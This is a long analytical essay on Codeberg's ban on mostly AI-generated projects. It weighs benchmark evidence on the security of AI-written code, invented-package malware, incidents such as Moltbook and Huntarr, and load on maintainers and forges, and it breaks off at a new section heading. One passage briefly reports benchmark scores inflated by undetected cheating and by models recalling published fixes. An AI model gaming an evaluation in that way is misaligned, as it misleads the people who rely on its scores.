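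Dependencies are a less obvious danger. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries. LLMs sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and publish malware under it. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 LLMs for *We Have a Package for You!*. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist.

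Those models are now old. Current agents usually install the packages and run the program, so they detect when a package doesn't exist. But if an attacker has registered a package under that name, the installation succeeds and the agent may miss the danger. Attackers also hijack real packages, as in the xz case, and that endangers handwritten programs just as much.

The clause's "harmful code" most naturally means malware, including malware that arrives through a package, because a rule against vulnerabilities would exclude nearly every large program, probably including Forgejo. If the term covers only malware, Codeberg's claim rests mainly on packages that AI models invent, and the evidence about those is dated. There is much more evidence for the claim if the term also covers vulnerabilities.

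### How researchers test working code for security

Ordinary software tests check that a program does what it should, so a program can pass all of them and still be easy to break into through behavior its developers didn't intend. Several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, therefore score whether code works separately from whether it is secure.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 LLMs on writing backends, the part of a web application that runs on a server and handles requests from users. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 web frameworks. The researchers ran each program in isolation, tested its functions and then attacked it with exploits that security experts had prepared. One task was an online calculator. If the program runs the user's formula as code without checking it, an attacker can enter a command instead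 and take control of the server.

OpenAI's o1 wrote a working program in 60% of the tasks, the highest rate. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rate of programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, at 35% of the tasks. For each model, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. The true share of vulnerable programs may be higher, because a program that withstood these attacks could still have other vulnerabilities.

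These models are far behind current ones, but BaxBench is still useful for judging Codeberg's claim because it had the models write whole applications from scratch, as vibe coders do.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on 186 changes to existing Python projects, which averaged 236,000 lines. They built each task, in a benchmark called SusVibes, from a real mistake:

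1. They found a change in which a project's developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and removed the whole feature that contained the flaw.
3. They asked an agent to write the feature again, from a description that didn't mention the flaw.
4. They ran the project's functional tests on the result, and then the security tests that had come with the fix.

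They also checked the security tests by hand and rewrote any that would have failed a safe solution for differing from the original.

One task, from the popular web framework Django, involved the function that checks a password at login. The safe version runs a fake check when there is no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version answered immediately in that case. It accepted and rejected passwords correctly, but an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

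Of the agents tested, SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code. It solved 57.0% of the tasks but only 11.8% securely, so about 21% of its working solutions were secure. Telling it which type of flaw to avoid raised the share solved securely only to 15.1%.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, has repeated the SusVibes test on newer models. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) uses 200 tasks from 108 projects. The company excludes some tasks from the score because passing their tests requires details that nobody could reasonably guess. It also gives no credit when an agent looks up the published fix or reproduces it from training data.

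In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported the highest score so far, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported a slightly lower score for OpenAI's model. The table compares both scores with earlier results. Its last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Result published | Model and coding tool | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure share of working code |
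|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 21% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60.3% | 12% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 28% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

The share of secure solutions has roughly doubled since 2025, but a user who accepts any working solution would still get a vulnerable one in about half of these tasks, much as in 2025. This is because the agents now also write working code for many tasks they used to fail, and much of that code is insecure.

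The Opus 4.5 row is relevant to Browne's argument because he dates his change of mind about AI-written code to that model. Opus 4.5 was much better than its predecessors at writing working software, but only about one in eight of its working solutions on this benchmark was secure.

Small differences between the rows mean little. Compagna's article on Astra gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one task. The coding tool matters much more. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor, according to Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5, take two*. Endor Labs has also had to correct some scores that were inflated by scoring errors and undetected cheating, as its *Recall, not reasoning* explains.

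Claude Opus 5 scored 32.4%, but would have scored 46.4% if Endor Labs had counted published fixes that the model recalled. A recalled fix helps a user as much as a new one, but someone who asks for a new program often needs protection against flaws that nobody has yet fixed in public.

Another 2026 study found a similar gap. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes tests by Ilya Kabanov on 200 tasks from SusVibes and another benchmark, CyberSecEval. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, solved 83% to 95% of the tasks but only 24% to 36% securely. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study but says it had no say in the tests or conclusions.

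Veracode, another security company, reports higher scores on simpler tasks. Veracode (2026) announced in October that the average model passed 62% of its security checks, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol shared the record of 73%. The models complete single functions in four programming languages, and a scanner checks each function for one of four types of flaw. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes five tasks for each combination of language and flaw, or 80 in total. A scanner can miss real flaws and flag harmless code, so scanning code is a weaker test than actually attacking it.

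The average hides large differences between types of flaw, according to *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026). Models passed 87.4% of the checks for weak encryption and 83.7% of those for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. They passed only 18% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into a web page that other visitors open, and 12.6% for log injection, in which an attacker puts false or harmful text into a program's records.

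Vonk attributes the difference to what each fix requires. A programmer can usually prevent cross-site scripting by choosing a safe function, and many frameworks do this automatically. To prevent log injection, the programmer has to trace user input through the program to see whether it reaches the log unfiltered. Models have improved a little at choosing safe functions but not at tracing input.

Vonk also found that Veracode's averages are inconsistent. The overall pass rate rose from the 56% that Veracode reported in July to 62% in October, but the average of the four flaw types rose only from about 49% to 50%. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the improvement may come from adding stronger models.

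A high pass rate on individual security checks can still leave most programs vulnerable, because an attacker may need only one flaw. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two agents to each build the same web application six times, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls. The agents met about 84% of the most important security requirements, which the researchers checked with 25 tests. If an application had an 84% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would have a 0.84^25, or about 1%, chance of passing all 25. Failures aren't really independent, so the true figure is probably higher.

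The framework mattered more than the agent in that study. Amplifying, the researchers' own group, reports that applications built with FastAPI scored 92% to 96% and those built with Next.js 73% to 75%, while the two agents were less than two points apart. For a FastAPI application at 94% per test, the same calculation gives about a 21% chance of passing every test. A vibe coder may gain more from choosing a framework with safe defaults than from paying for a different model.

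### Vulnerabilities in released software

Benchmarks use artificial assignments, whereas Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar examines released software. It looks for AI-written code behind the entries in public vulnerability databases. For each flaw, the researchers find the change that fixed it, trace the faulty code back to the change that introduced it, and check whether that change carries an AI tool's name. They attributed 6 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 to AI-written code, 15 in February and 35 in March.

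These counts are almost certainly too low. Many tools leave no trace, and developers can delete the line that names the tool. The smallest projects are also largely missing, because researchers rarely examine programs that hardly anyone uses. Codeberg's "ghost projects" could have many vulnerabilities that no database lists.

The rise is also hard to interpret because developers published more AI-written code each month and more people were searching for flaws. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 35 vulnerabilities to compare with human code without knowing how much AI-written code there was. The databases list several thousand new vulnerabilities a month, most of them with no known link to AI.

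Two incidents from early 2026 show more clearly what goes wrong. Huntarr is a self-hosted open-source application that searches for films and episodes missing from a home media collection. It connects to several other programs and stores their API keys, which are passwords that programs use with each other. In February a user published a security review of the code, which showed that anyone who could reach Huntarr over the network could get those keys by sending a request to its settings, without logging in. The reviewer thought the program was vibe-coded, although outsiders can't tell exactly how much of it an LLM wrote. The developer took the code offline soon afterwards.

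Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a single line of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Including the key there is normal with the database service Moltbook used, as long as the developer adds rules that limit what each visitor can see and change. Moltbook didn't have those rules, so the key let anyone read and alter the database, including about 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz.

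A competent human reviewer would probably have caught both flaws quickly. For Huntarr, the reviewer would have listed the requests the application answers and checked that each sensitive one requires a login. For Moltbook, checking the database's access rules would have been enough. Both flaws were easier to spot than Django's timing problem, which an experienced programmer could easily overlook. These incidents are therefore better evidence of missing review than of any weakness peculiar to LLMs, and people who write code by hand make the same mistakes.

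### How human programmers compare

SusVibes can't show whether LLMs write less secure code than people do, because Zhao and colleagues included a task only if a human developer's earlier version had passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. Those human versions would score 100% for working code and 0% for secure code. Comparing Fable 5.1's secure share of 43% with that 0% would favour the LLM, because the researchers chose features that people had got wrong.

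Earlier experiments compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. Perry and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023) gave 47 participants several security-related tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (*Lost at C*, 2023) asked 58 students to program a shopping list and found that the assisted group made critical security mistakes at most 10% more often. Both experiments used early assistants that suggested code while a person put the program together, so they show little about current agents. Overconfidence may well be a bigger problem, though, when users don't read the code.

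Critics of the ban can also point to the flaws that AI tools now find in human-written software. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities in some of the most heavily tested open-source projects, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades (quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*, 2026). In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, which is publicly available, had matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding vulnerabilities, in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

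The most prominent case so far concerns PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

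These discoveries show that software can be unsafe even after years of human attention. We can't conclude from them that human code is as insecure as AI-written code, because they don't include a rate of flaws for either. PHP is also very different from the projects Codeberg excludes. It has so many users that people had a strong reason to pay for an audit, and its maintainers could release a fix quickly. An abandoned program may have nobody to fix a flaw, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

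None of these studies compares a mostly generated project with the average handwritten hobby project that nobody else has reviewed, which would be the fairest comparison for Codeberg. Researchers could give BaxBench's tasks to a representative group of hobby programmers working without AI and attack their programs with the same exploits. Vero and colleagues tried their exploits on some human-written programs, but only to improve the exploits.

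An LLM might well do better than a beginner on standard precautions. Veracode's results suggest that models usually choose sound encryption and safe database queries, which many beginners don't know they need. But an LLM also lets beginners build riskier software. A beginner who might otherwise have written a script to rename photos on a single computer, where there is little to attack, can publish a photo-sharing site with accounts, uploads and payments in a weekend. The site could expose far more people than the script, even if it had fewer flaws per line.

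### Authorship and review

Kabanov's tests suggest that the way people use a model makes a large difference to security, which wouldn't be the case if AI authorship itself were the problem. Lagonsin reports that a general instruction to follow good security practice raised the share of working and secure solutions by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in existing projects. Asking the models to reason harder didn't help security and halved the number of working solutions.

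Separate security steps helped much more. When Kabanov had the models first write a threat model (a list of possible attacks and defences), 43% to 49% of solutions were working and secure, compared with 24% to 36% without it. A security review of the finished code raised that share to between 47% and 56%, so about half were still broken, insecure or both. The two steps made the work four to five times as expensive.

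Kabanov also found cases where a model described the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code. A reviewer could have noticed this by comparing the code with the plan, even without expert knowledge of the attack.

Models do much better when security is their only task. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether they can find and fix security bugs, Meta's Muse Wonder led in November with 80%. GPT-6 Luna scored 76% for 13 cents per test. The tasks differ too much from those in SusVibes for a direct comparison, but a developer can evidently buy a useful automated check cheaply. This check is less independent than another person's review, because a model that misses a danger while writing code may miss it again while reviewing.

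Human review costs much more than generating the code. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculated the cost of review for Endor Labs' test of Fable 5.1. The model produced 156 working solutions for $672, and 67 of them were secure, but nobody could tell which 67 without checking them all. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, that would cost $7,800, more than eleven times as much as generating the code. Endor Labs has an interest in making review look expensive, but the calculation is simple, and review would still cost much more than generation if the cost of checking each solution fell by half.

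A programmer who types 9,000 lines by hand has to think about each of them at least once. An agent can produce that much code overnight, and reading it properly would take days. Many people won't do that, especially if the program already works. A high share of AI-written code is therefore a reasonable warning sign that nobody has reviewed it, even if the code is no worse line by line than code written by hand.

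Reading the code isn't always enough, though. Haynes gives an example from the programming language Vyper, whose compiler stored a list's new length before copying its contents. This let a program write outside the memory set aside for the list. Reversing the two steps fixed the problem, but every functional test passed in either order. Most hobby programmers could read those lines several times and see nothing wrong. Vyper's human developers had missed the problem too, so review by the author alone is a weak safeguard against this kind of flaw, whether or not the author used an LLM.

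The evidence therefore supports Codeberg's worry about software that nobody qualified has checked, particularly if it handles passwords or is open to the internet. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues describe this risk more closely than the clause does when they write about projects "without any meaningful human oversight". As Borisov noted, the clause makes no exception for reviewed code.

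## Whether generated projects drain or add to the free-software commons

Copying a free program takes nothing away from the people who already have it, and a generated photo sorter that nobody downloads does no harm to other photo sorters. The existence of generated code therefore can't by itself justify Codeberg's complaint about pollution. But a forge has limited storage and computing time, and maintainers have limited attention. The clause restricts only the hosting of generated projects, which mostly uses storage and computing time. Sending generated code or bug reports to somebody else's project mostly uses the maintainers' attention.

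### Crawlers and hardware prices

Codeberg had trouble with crawlers long before the ban. In an earlier post, it described blocking several large ranges of internet addresses without being able to identify who was behind the traffic. In August 2025, crawlers got past Anubis, a tool that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before the page loads, and slowed the site for everyone. Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* mentions that some of the crawlers came from networks operated by Huawei.

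Other small forges have the same problem. SourceHut also installed Anubis, and its founder rejected the advice to make the site more efficient or negotiate with AI companies. DeVault (2025) argued in *You cannot have our user's data* that small operators have much less time and money for this than the companies do. According to Ben (2025), the Haskell developers moved their forge behind Cloudflare, a commercial filtering service, partly because of crawlers and partly because Anubis had broken some pages.

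In August 2026, the forge of Friendica, a free social-networking program, recorded 141,090 Anubis challenges from 136,393 different addresses in about four hours. Blocking addresses would have been useless because almost every request came from a new one. Most of the traffic went to a single project's list of pull requests. utzer (2026), who reported the figures, suspected a network of hijacked or rented home connections but didn't know who was using it. An AI company may therefore not have been responsible.

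Crawlers load whatever is public, so they would keep crawling Codeberg even if it removed every generated project. The ban might reduce their traffic slightly, because AI agents make changes quickly and each change adds pages. But large handwritten projects with long histories also have many pages.

AI data centres compete with other buyers for memory chips, including the kind used in solid-state drives, which pushes up prices. Codeberg can't do much about those prices, but refusing generated projects can affect how many drives it has to buy.

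### How much load generated projects cause

The best evidence that AI agents can strain a forge comes from GitHub. In April its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said that users had made 1 billion commits, or recorded changes, in 2025 and were now making 275 million a week (quoted in Willison 2026). By August the monthly total had doubled from 1.4 to 2.9 billion. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reported that GitHub blamed an outage of more than seven hours on equipment that couldn't keep up.

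According to basilsworkshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, GitHub attributed its growth to agents. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub planned in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, but by February thought it would need a thirtyfold increase. A participant in the online discussion *GitHub employees what's going on?* was less convinced, recalling that GitHub's reliability problems began before the boom in agents.

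Commit counts also exaggerate the extra work for the servers. Daigle said that GitHub's CI/CD service ran for 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 and had reached 2.1 billion in one unfinished week in April. Computing time had slightly more than doubled, while weekly commits had risen about fourteenfold from the 2025 average. Computing time per commit therefore fell from roughly 52 minutes to 8, so many of the new commits probably trigger little or no testing.

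Codeberg has published details about its servers, but not how much of their load comes from generated projects. In January 2022, its machines were running at about 53% of capacity, and it planned to expand as they approached 66% (Codeberg, 2022). The newsletter sent after its 2025 assembly describes three servers, two new 8-terabyte drives, more than 300,000 repositories, and a database that slowed down every few days until somebody restarted Forgejo. Codeberg had 1,691 paying members when it announced its first public budget, for 2026. Neither these reports nor the July blog post divides the load by type of project.

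A rough calculation suggests that most generated projects cost very little to store. If the drive that now costs 3,700 euros holds 8 terabytes, like the two Codeberg bought in 2025, it would have room for about 3,300 projects that each use the most storage Codeberg allows without prior permission. Each project would cost about 1.10 euros to store, or 3.30 euros if Codeberg keeps three copies. A 20-megabyte project would cost less than one cent per copy. Codeberg also pays for servers, electricity and staff, but those costs don't rise much with each small project.

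A few heavy projects can greatly increase the storage needed. If somebody publishes a 200-megabyte release for each of six platforms every day and keeps them all, the project grows by about 440 gigabytes a year, as much as 22,000 small projects. Computing time is easier to ration because a build can usually wait. In the 2025 newsletter, Codeberg considered running builds on old servers for the few hours a day when solar panels could power them.

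The administrators could settle much of this by listing the hundred projects that use the most storage and computing time, then counting how many are generated projects with one developer and hardly any users. The ban could save real money if sixty fit that description, but if only three do, Codeberg could have written to their developers instead.

### How AI agents can reduce maintainers' rewards

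Codeberg's "vicious cycle" resembles the economic model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, which appeared six months before the vote. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to free software when people use it through AI agents instead of directly.

In their model, a developer puts work into building a program before knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to publish it. Publishing takes more work, such as writing documentation, so it is worthwhile only if the program will attract enough users. Each user brings the developer some reward, such as money, reputation or a job offer. Users choose a program, then use it directly or through an agent.

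Coding agents make existing software easier to build on, so new programs cost less to develop. But somebody whose agent installs a package may never read its documentation, report a bug or notice that its author sells support. Koren and colleagues assume that only people who use a package without an agent reward its developer, so if a share *v* of users rely on agents, the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* times its former level.

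If 70% of users go through an agent, then with parameter values that Koren and colleagues consider plausible, development costs fall by about 12% and the reward per user falls by 70%. Even with the lower costs, fewer developers would start new projects if the reward fell by more than about 11%. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for this case in the short run, when only developers use agents and rewards stay the same, and in the long run, when ordinary users switch to agents too.

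| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Programs developed | +16% | −74% |
| Programs published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of published programs | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the model, users gain at first because developers build more programs and publish only the better ones. In the long run, users lose despite better tools because they have far fewer programs to choose from. Developers expect to break even in both cases because newcomers keep arriving until no profit is left. The model doesn't include the AI companies' profits.

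The long-run loss depends on people switching more readily between direct use and an agent than between two packages. If the opposite were true, users would be better off. Koren and colleagues' assumption is reasonable, since an agent gives access to the same package, but their estimate for switching between packages comes from a study of video games.

Some evidence suggests that rewards are falling. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though more people than ever were using the toolkit. A study that Koren and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, by about 25% within six months.

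Tailwind sells products to people who visit its site, so it fits the model unusually well. Many maintainers earn nothing from their users, and companies and foundations pay some others regardless of how people use the software. But Koren and colleagues calculate that if users of agents contributed nothing, at least 84% of developers' rewards would have to come from such sources for new projects to keep starting at the old rate.

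The model supports Codeberg's worry about collaboration more than its ban. Maintainers lose rewards when people use their packages through agents, whether those people publish the result on Codeberg or GitHub or keep it private. To support maintainers without slowing AI adoption, Koren and colleagues propose grants and a scheme in which AI companies share subscription revenue according to which packages their agents use, much as music streaming services pay musicians.

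Tailwind's rising downloads also complicate Codeberg's claim that people with LLMs write everything from scratch. Agents evidently still install many existing packages, but the maintainers hear less from the people who use them.

### How much attention AI-written contributions take

Someone can generate a pull request in minutes that takes a reviewer an hour to check. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource but together they exhaust it. Here the resource is reviewers' time, which was already short before LLMs.

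In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests to 294 popular GitHub projects in 2025 with a forecast based on 2023 and 2024. Developers sent 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 more a week. The share that maintainers merged was about 1% below the forecast. For people who had contributed to a project only once, it was 18% below, or about nine percentage points.

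The title compares these contributions to an attack that overwhelms a server, but 520 extra pull requests across 294 projects is fewer than two per project per week. About 497 of them came from people who contributed more than once, which doesn't fit the usual complaint about strangers who send one generated change and disappear. A few projects could still be in serious trouble despite the low average. Afroz and colleagues had no comparable projects without AI, so they couldn't separate its effect from other changes in 2025.

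They expected issues (bug reports and requests) to increase, but the number was 8% below the forecast. Their results for issues are less reliable than those for pull requests, because the same method also found significant changes in issues when they pretended that the AI surge had begun a year earlier.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) instead counted pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop" or something similar. It found 1,786 of them through July 2026, in 76 of the 10,000 popular projects searched. Two projects, the Python library click and Hugging Face's transformers, accounted for 42%. The monthly total rose from 62 in January to 342 in May and then stayed about the same.

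The real number must be higher, because many maintainers close a bad pull request without labelling it. The labelled ones were mostly small, with a median of 33 added lines, and maintainers typically closed them within three days. Only 14% of the contributors disclosed using AI.

AI-written contributions do much better when they come from people who know the project. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 ordinary ones by the same people in the same projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among those accepted, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others needed no changes, and the rest needed about the same amount of revision in both groups. The pull requests date from early 2025, so newer agents may do better. But the people who sent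 them were already involved in the projects, and a stranger's generated changes might not do as well.

Other measurements suggest that AI-generated code makes some extra work for reviewers. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code. In their own survey of 239 practitioners, most reviewers didn't reject AI-written code outright, but they wanted a limited change, a clear reason for it, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code.

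Maintainers can hand some of the reviewing to AI. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI agents were the only recorded reviewers for about 58% of the agent-written pull requests that received a review. People alone reviewed 8%, compared with 25% of reviewed human-written pull requests. This saves maintainers' attention, but some of the code may reach users without a person having read it. The study may understate human review, because maintainers can look at a change without leaving a comment.

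### curl's bug reports

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. For years the project paid people who reported vulnerabilities. During 2025, AI-written reports with invented functions and crashes became so common that the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to Afroz and colleagues. Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, LWN reported. Banning them failed because they could open new accounts. The project ended the payments in January 2026.

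The reports then improved quickly. By April, about 15% to 16% were again confirmed vulnerabilities, although there were twice as many reports and nearly all showed signs of AI, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Stenberg mainly credits better tools and that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js have seen the same change. The end of payments may also have discouraged people who were only after the money. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

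His workload got worse anyway. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024 and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. During one week in October, curl received about ten a day. In his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that each report takes hours to days. Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people full time.

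On 26 October, the curl project began asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers longer to exploit them, but writes that the maintainers had to do something to survive.

In November, an automated service from Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that eleven of the bugs were still unfixed about two weeks later. He also notes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into.

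Accurate reports improve curl but still exhaust its maintainers. Codeberg's complaint about low-effort contributions is therefore partly out of date for curl's security reports, but its concern about maintainers' time still applies. curl keeps a backup of its code on Codeberg, but a hosting ban would have made no difference to these reports, because people can send a bug report without publishing a generated project.

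### What generated software adds

LLMs also bring people and work into free software. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted more than 36 million new developers on the site in a year, and linked this partly to the launch of a free version of Copilot. Many may never publish anything useful, but some can now make a program they previously could only have asked someone else to make.

Coding agents help maintainers with jobs they tend to put off. Watanabe and colleagues found that 18.8% of the Claude Code pull requests they classified added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the ordinary ones. Documentation and code clean-up were also more common. In one project, an agent raised the share of code covered by tests from 70% to 94%. A developer who works alone has nobody to delegate these jobs to, so an agent may help them more than it helps a large team. The program could also stay maintained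 for longer if people later use an LLM to fix its bugs.

Codeberg is right that most generated projects will probably never attract a community, but most projects before LLMs didn't either. Koren and colleagues examined about 125 million GitHub repositories in GHTorrent, an archive that predates today's coding agents, and found that only 10.3 million, or 8%, had ever received a star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Stars aren't a direct measure of maintenance, because a repository without one can still be useful to its author and a popular one can be abandoned.

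Codeberg's claim would be stronger if generated projects were abandoned sooner than comparable handwritten ones. Researchers could follow both groups for a couple of years and count how many still get fixes and how many outsiders report bugs. The studies here don't make this comparison. Until somebody does, the large number of generated projects shows mainly that more people are publishing, and each ignored project does the public little harm beyond using some storage and lengthening search results.

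### Whether refusing projects changes how people contribute elsewhere

Codeberg hopes its terms will send a signal, and some developers may well take more care with their contributions, but there are reasons to expect a small effect. Afroz and colleagues' sources describe people who generate pull requests to fill their GitHub profiles and impress employers. Losing the right to host a project on Codeberg doesn't affect that motive. In Raskin and colleagues' data, the typical author of a flagged pull request had sent only one, so punishing people afterwards wouldn't prevent much.

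A project's own rules affect its workload more directly. In October, Stenberg described in his weekly report a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests to curl, some from people who didn't seem to understand what their agent had written. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. When Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners which measures they would adopt, 73% favoured stricter automated tests and 71% closing obviously bad submissions without review.

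Codeberg could learn more from its own records by comparing pull requests to its projects before and after July 2026 with those to similar projects on another forge. The results might disappoint Codeberg. It would like people to improve an existing photo sorter, for example, instead of publishing a new one. If somebody does so but keeps using an LLM, the photo sorter's maintainer has another AI-written pull request to review, whereas a separate program would have taken up only a few megabytes on a server.

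## Whether the rule fits the reasons: "mostly", detection and enforcement

Codeberg's reasons for the ban are doubtful licences, unchecked code, wasted resources and software that nobody else will maintain. Its clause instead excludes projects based on whether AI tools wrote most of the code. The informal guidelines at the end of the July blog post take some of those reasons into account, so moderators will probably allow projects that the clause forbids.

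### The informal guidelines

Codeberg considers the new rule unlikely to affect:

- projects with an active community that looks after the software
- projects with a significant history from before LLMs
- maintainers who accepted LLM-written contributions from other people, knowingly or not, if the project doesn't otherwise rely heavily on LLMs

It discourages the following but will probably tolerate them, as it does private repositories:

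- side projects and experiments that need few resources
- specialised tools and scripts that would probably never have found a community, even as handwritten code

It may no longer welcome:

- projects that LLM agents create autonomously
- projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs
- projects that use far more storage or computing than the same people could have needed for handwritten work
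- projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools for using LLMs
- users who send LLM-written contributions to projects that forbid them

Community, history and use of resources matter here, although the clause doesn't mention them. The groups also overlap. If all twenty maintainers of a popular program use agents, the program has an active community but also relies heavily on LLMs. Codeberg doesn't say which consideration takes priority.

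Developers can depend less on the guidelines than on the terms. Members voted for the clause, while the post calls the guidelines "early, but informal", so moderators could presumably change them without a vote.

### Four test projects

Four invented projects show how far the clause, the guidelines and the reasons agree:

- **A recipe manager.** One person maintains it. An agent wrote 80% of its 5,000 lines, and the developer has read and tested all of them but changed few.
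- **A map editor.** Twelve people maintain it. They have 60,000 handwritten lines from before LLMs and 20,000 newer ones, of which agents wrote 15,000.
- **A chat server.** An agent wrote all 40,000 lines in a few weeks and nobody has read them. Every change triggers builds for six platforms, and the program has almost no users.
- **A subtitle script.** An LLM wrote its 60 lines. The author used it once and then uploaded it.

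| | Recipe manager | Map editor | Chat server | Subtitle script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clause | Forbids it | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| The guidelines | Unclear: heavy LLM use, but a small side project | Unlikely to affect it | May no longer welcome it | Discourage but tolerate it |
| Enforceable licence | Doubtful for most of the code | Sound for the old code | Doubtful for all of the code | Doubtful, but little to protect |
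| Other people's code | Possible | Possible in the new code | Possible | Less likely in 60 lines |
| Harmful code | Review lowers the risk | Review by several people lowers the risk | Strong objection | Anyone can check it in minutes |
| Storage and computing | No objection | Justified by its users | Strong objection | No objection |
| Collaboration | Weak objection | No objection | Strong objection | Single-use software |
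| Ethical objections to LLMs | Apply | Apply | Apply | Apply |

Only the chat server does badly on nearly every count, but the clause treats all three projects the same way. The guidelines distinguish between them much better. The blog post's argument suggests treating the script more strictly than the guidelines do, because it is the sort of single-use software that Codeberg complained would "pollute" the commons. But storing it takes almost no resources, so leniency makes sense if Codeberg mainly wants to save resources.

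The clause's two reasons support different rules for a project like the recipe manager. The developer's review addresses much of the worry about harmful code, so an exception for reviewed projects would fit the security reason. But reading code doesn't give anyone copyright in it, so the copyright reason supports no such exception. Having a community doesn't create copyright either, so the guidelines depart from the copyright reason when they favour projects that have a community.

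The ethical objections apply to all four projects, including the map editor that Codeberg would keep.

### What "mostly" could mean

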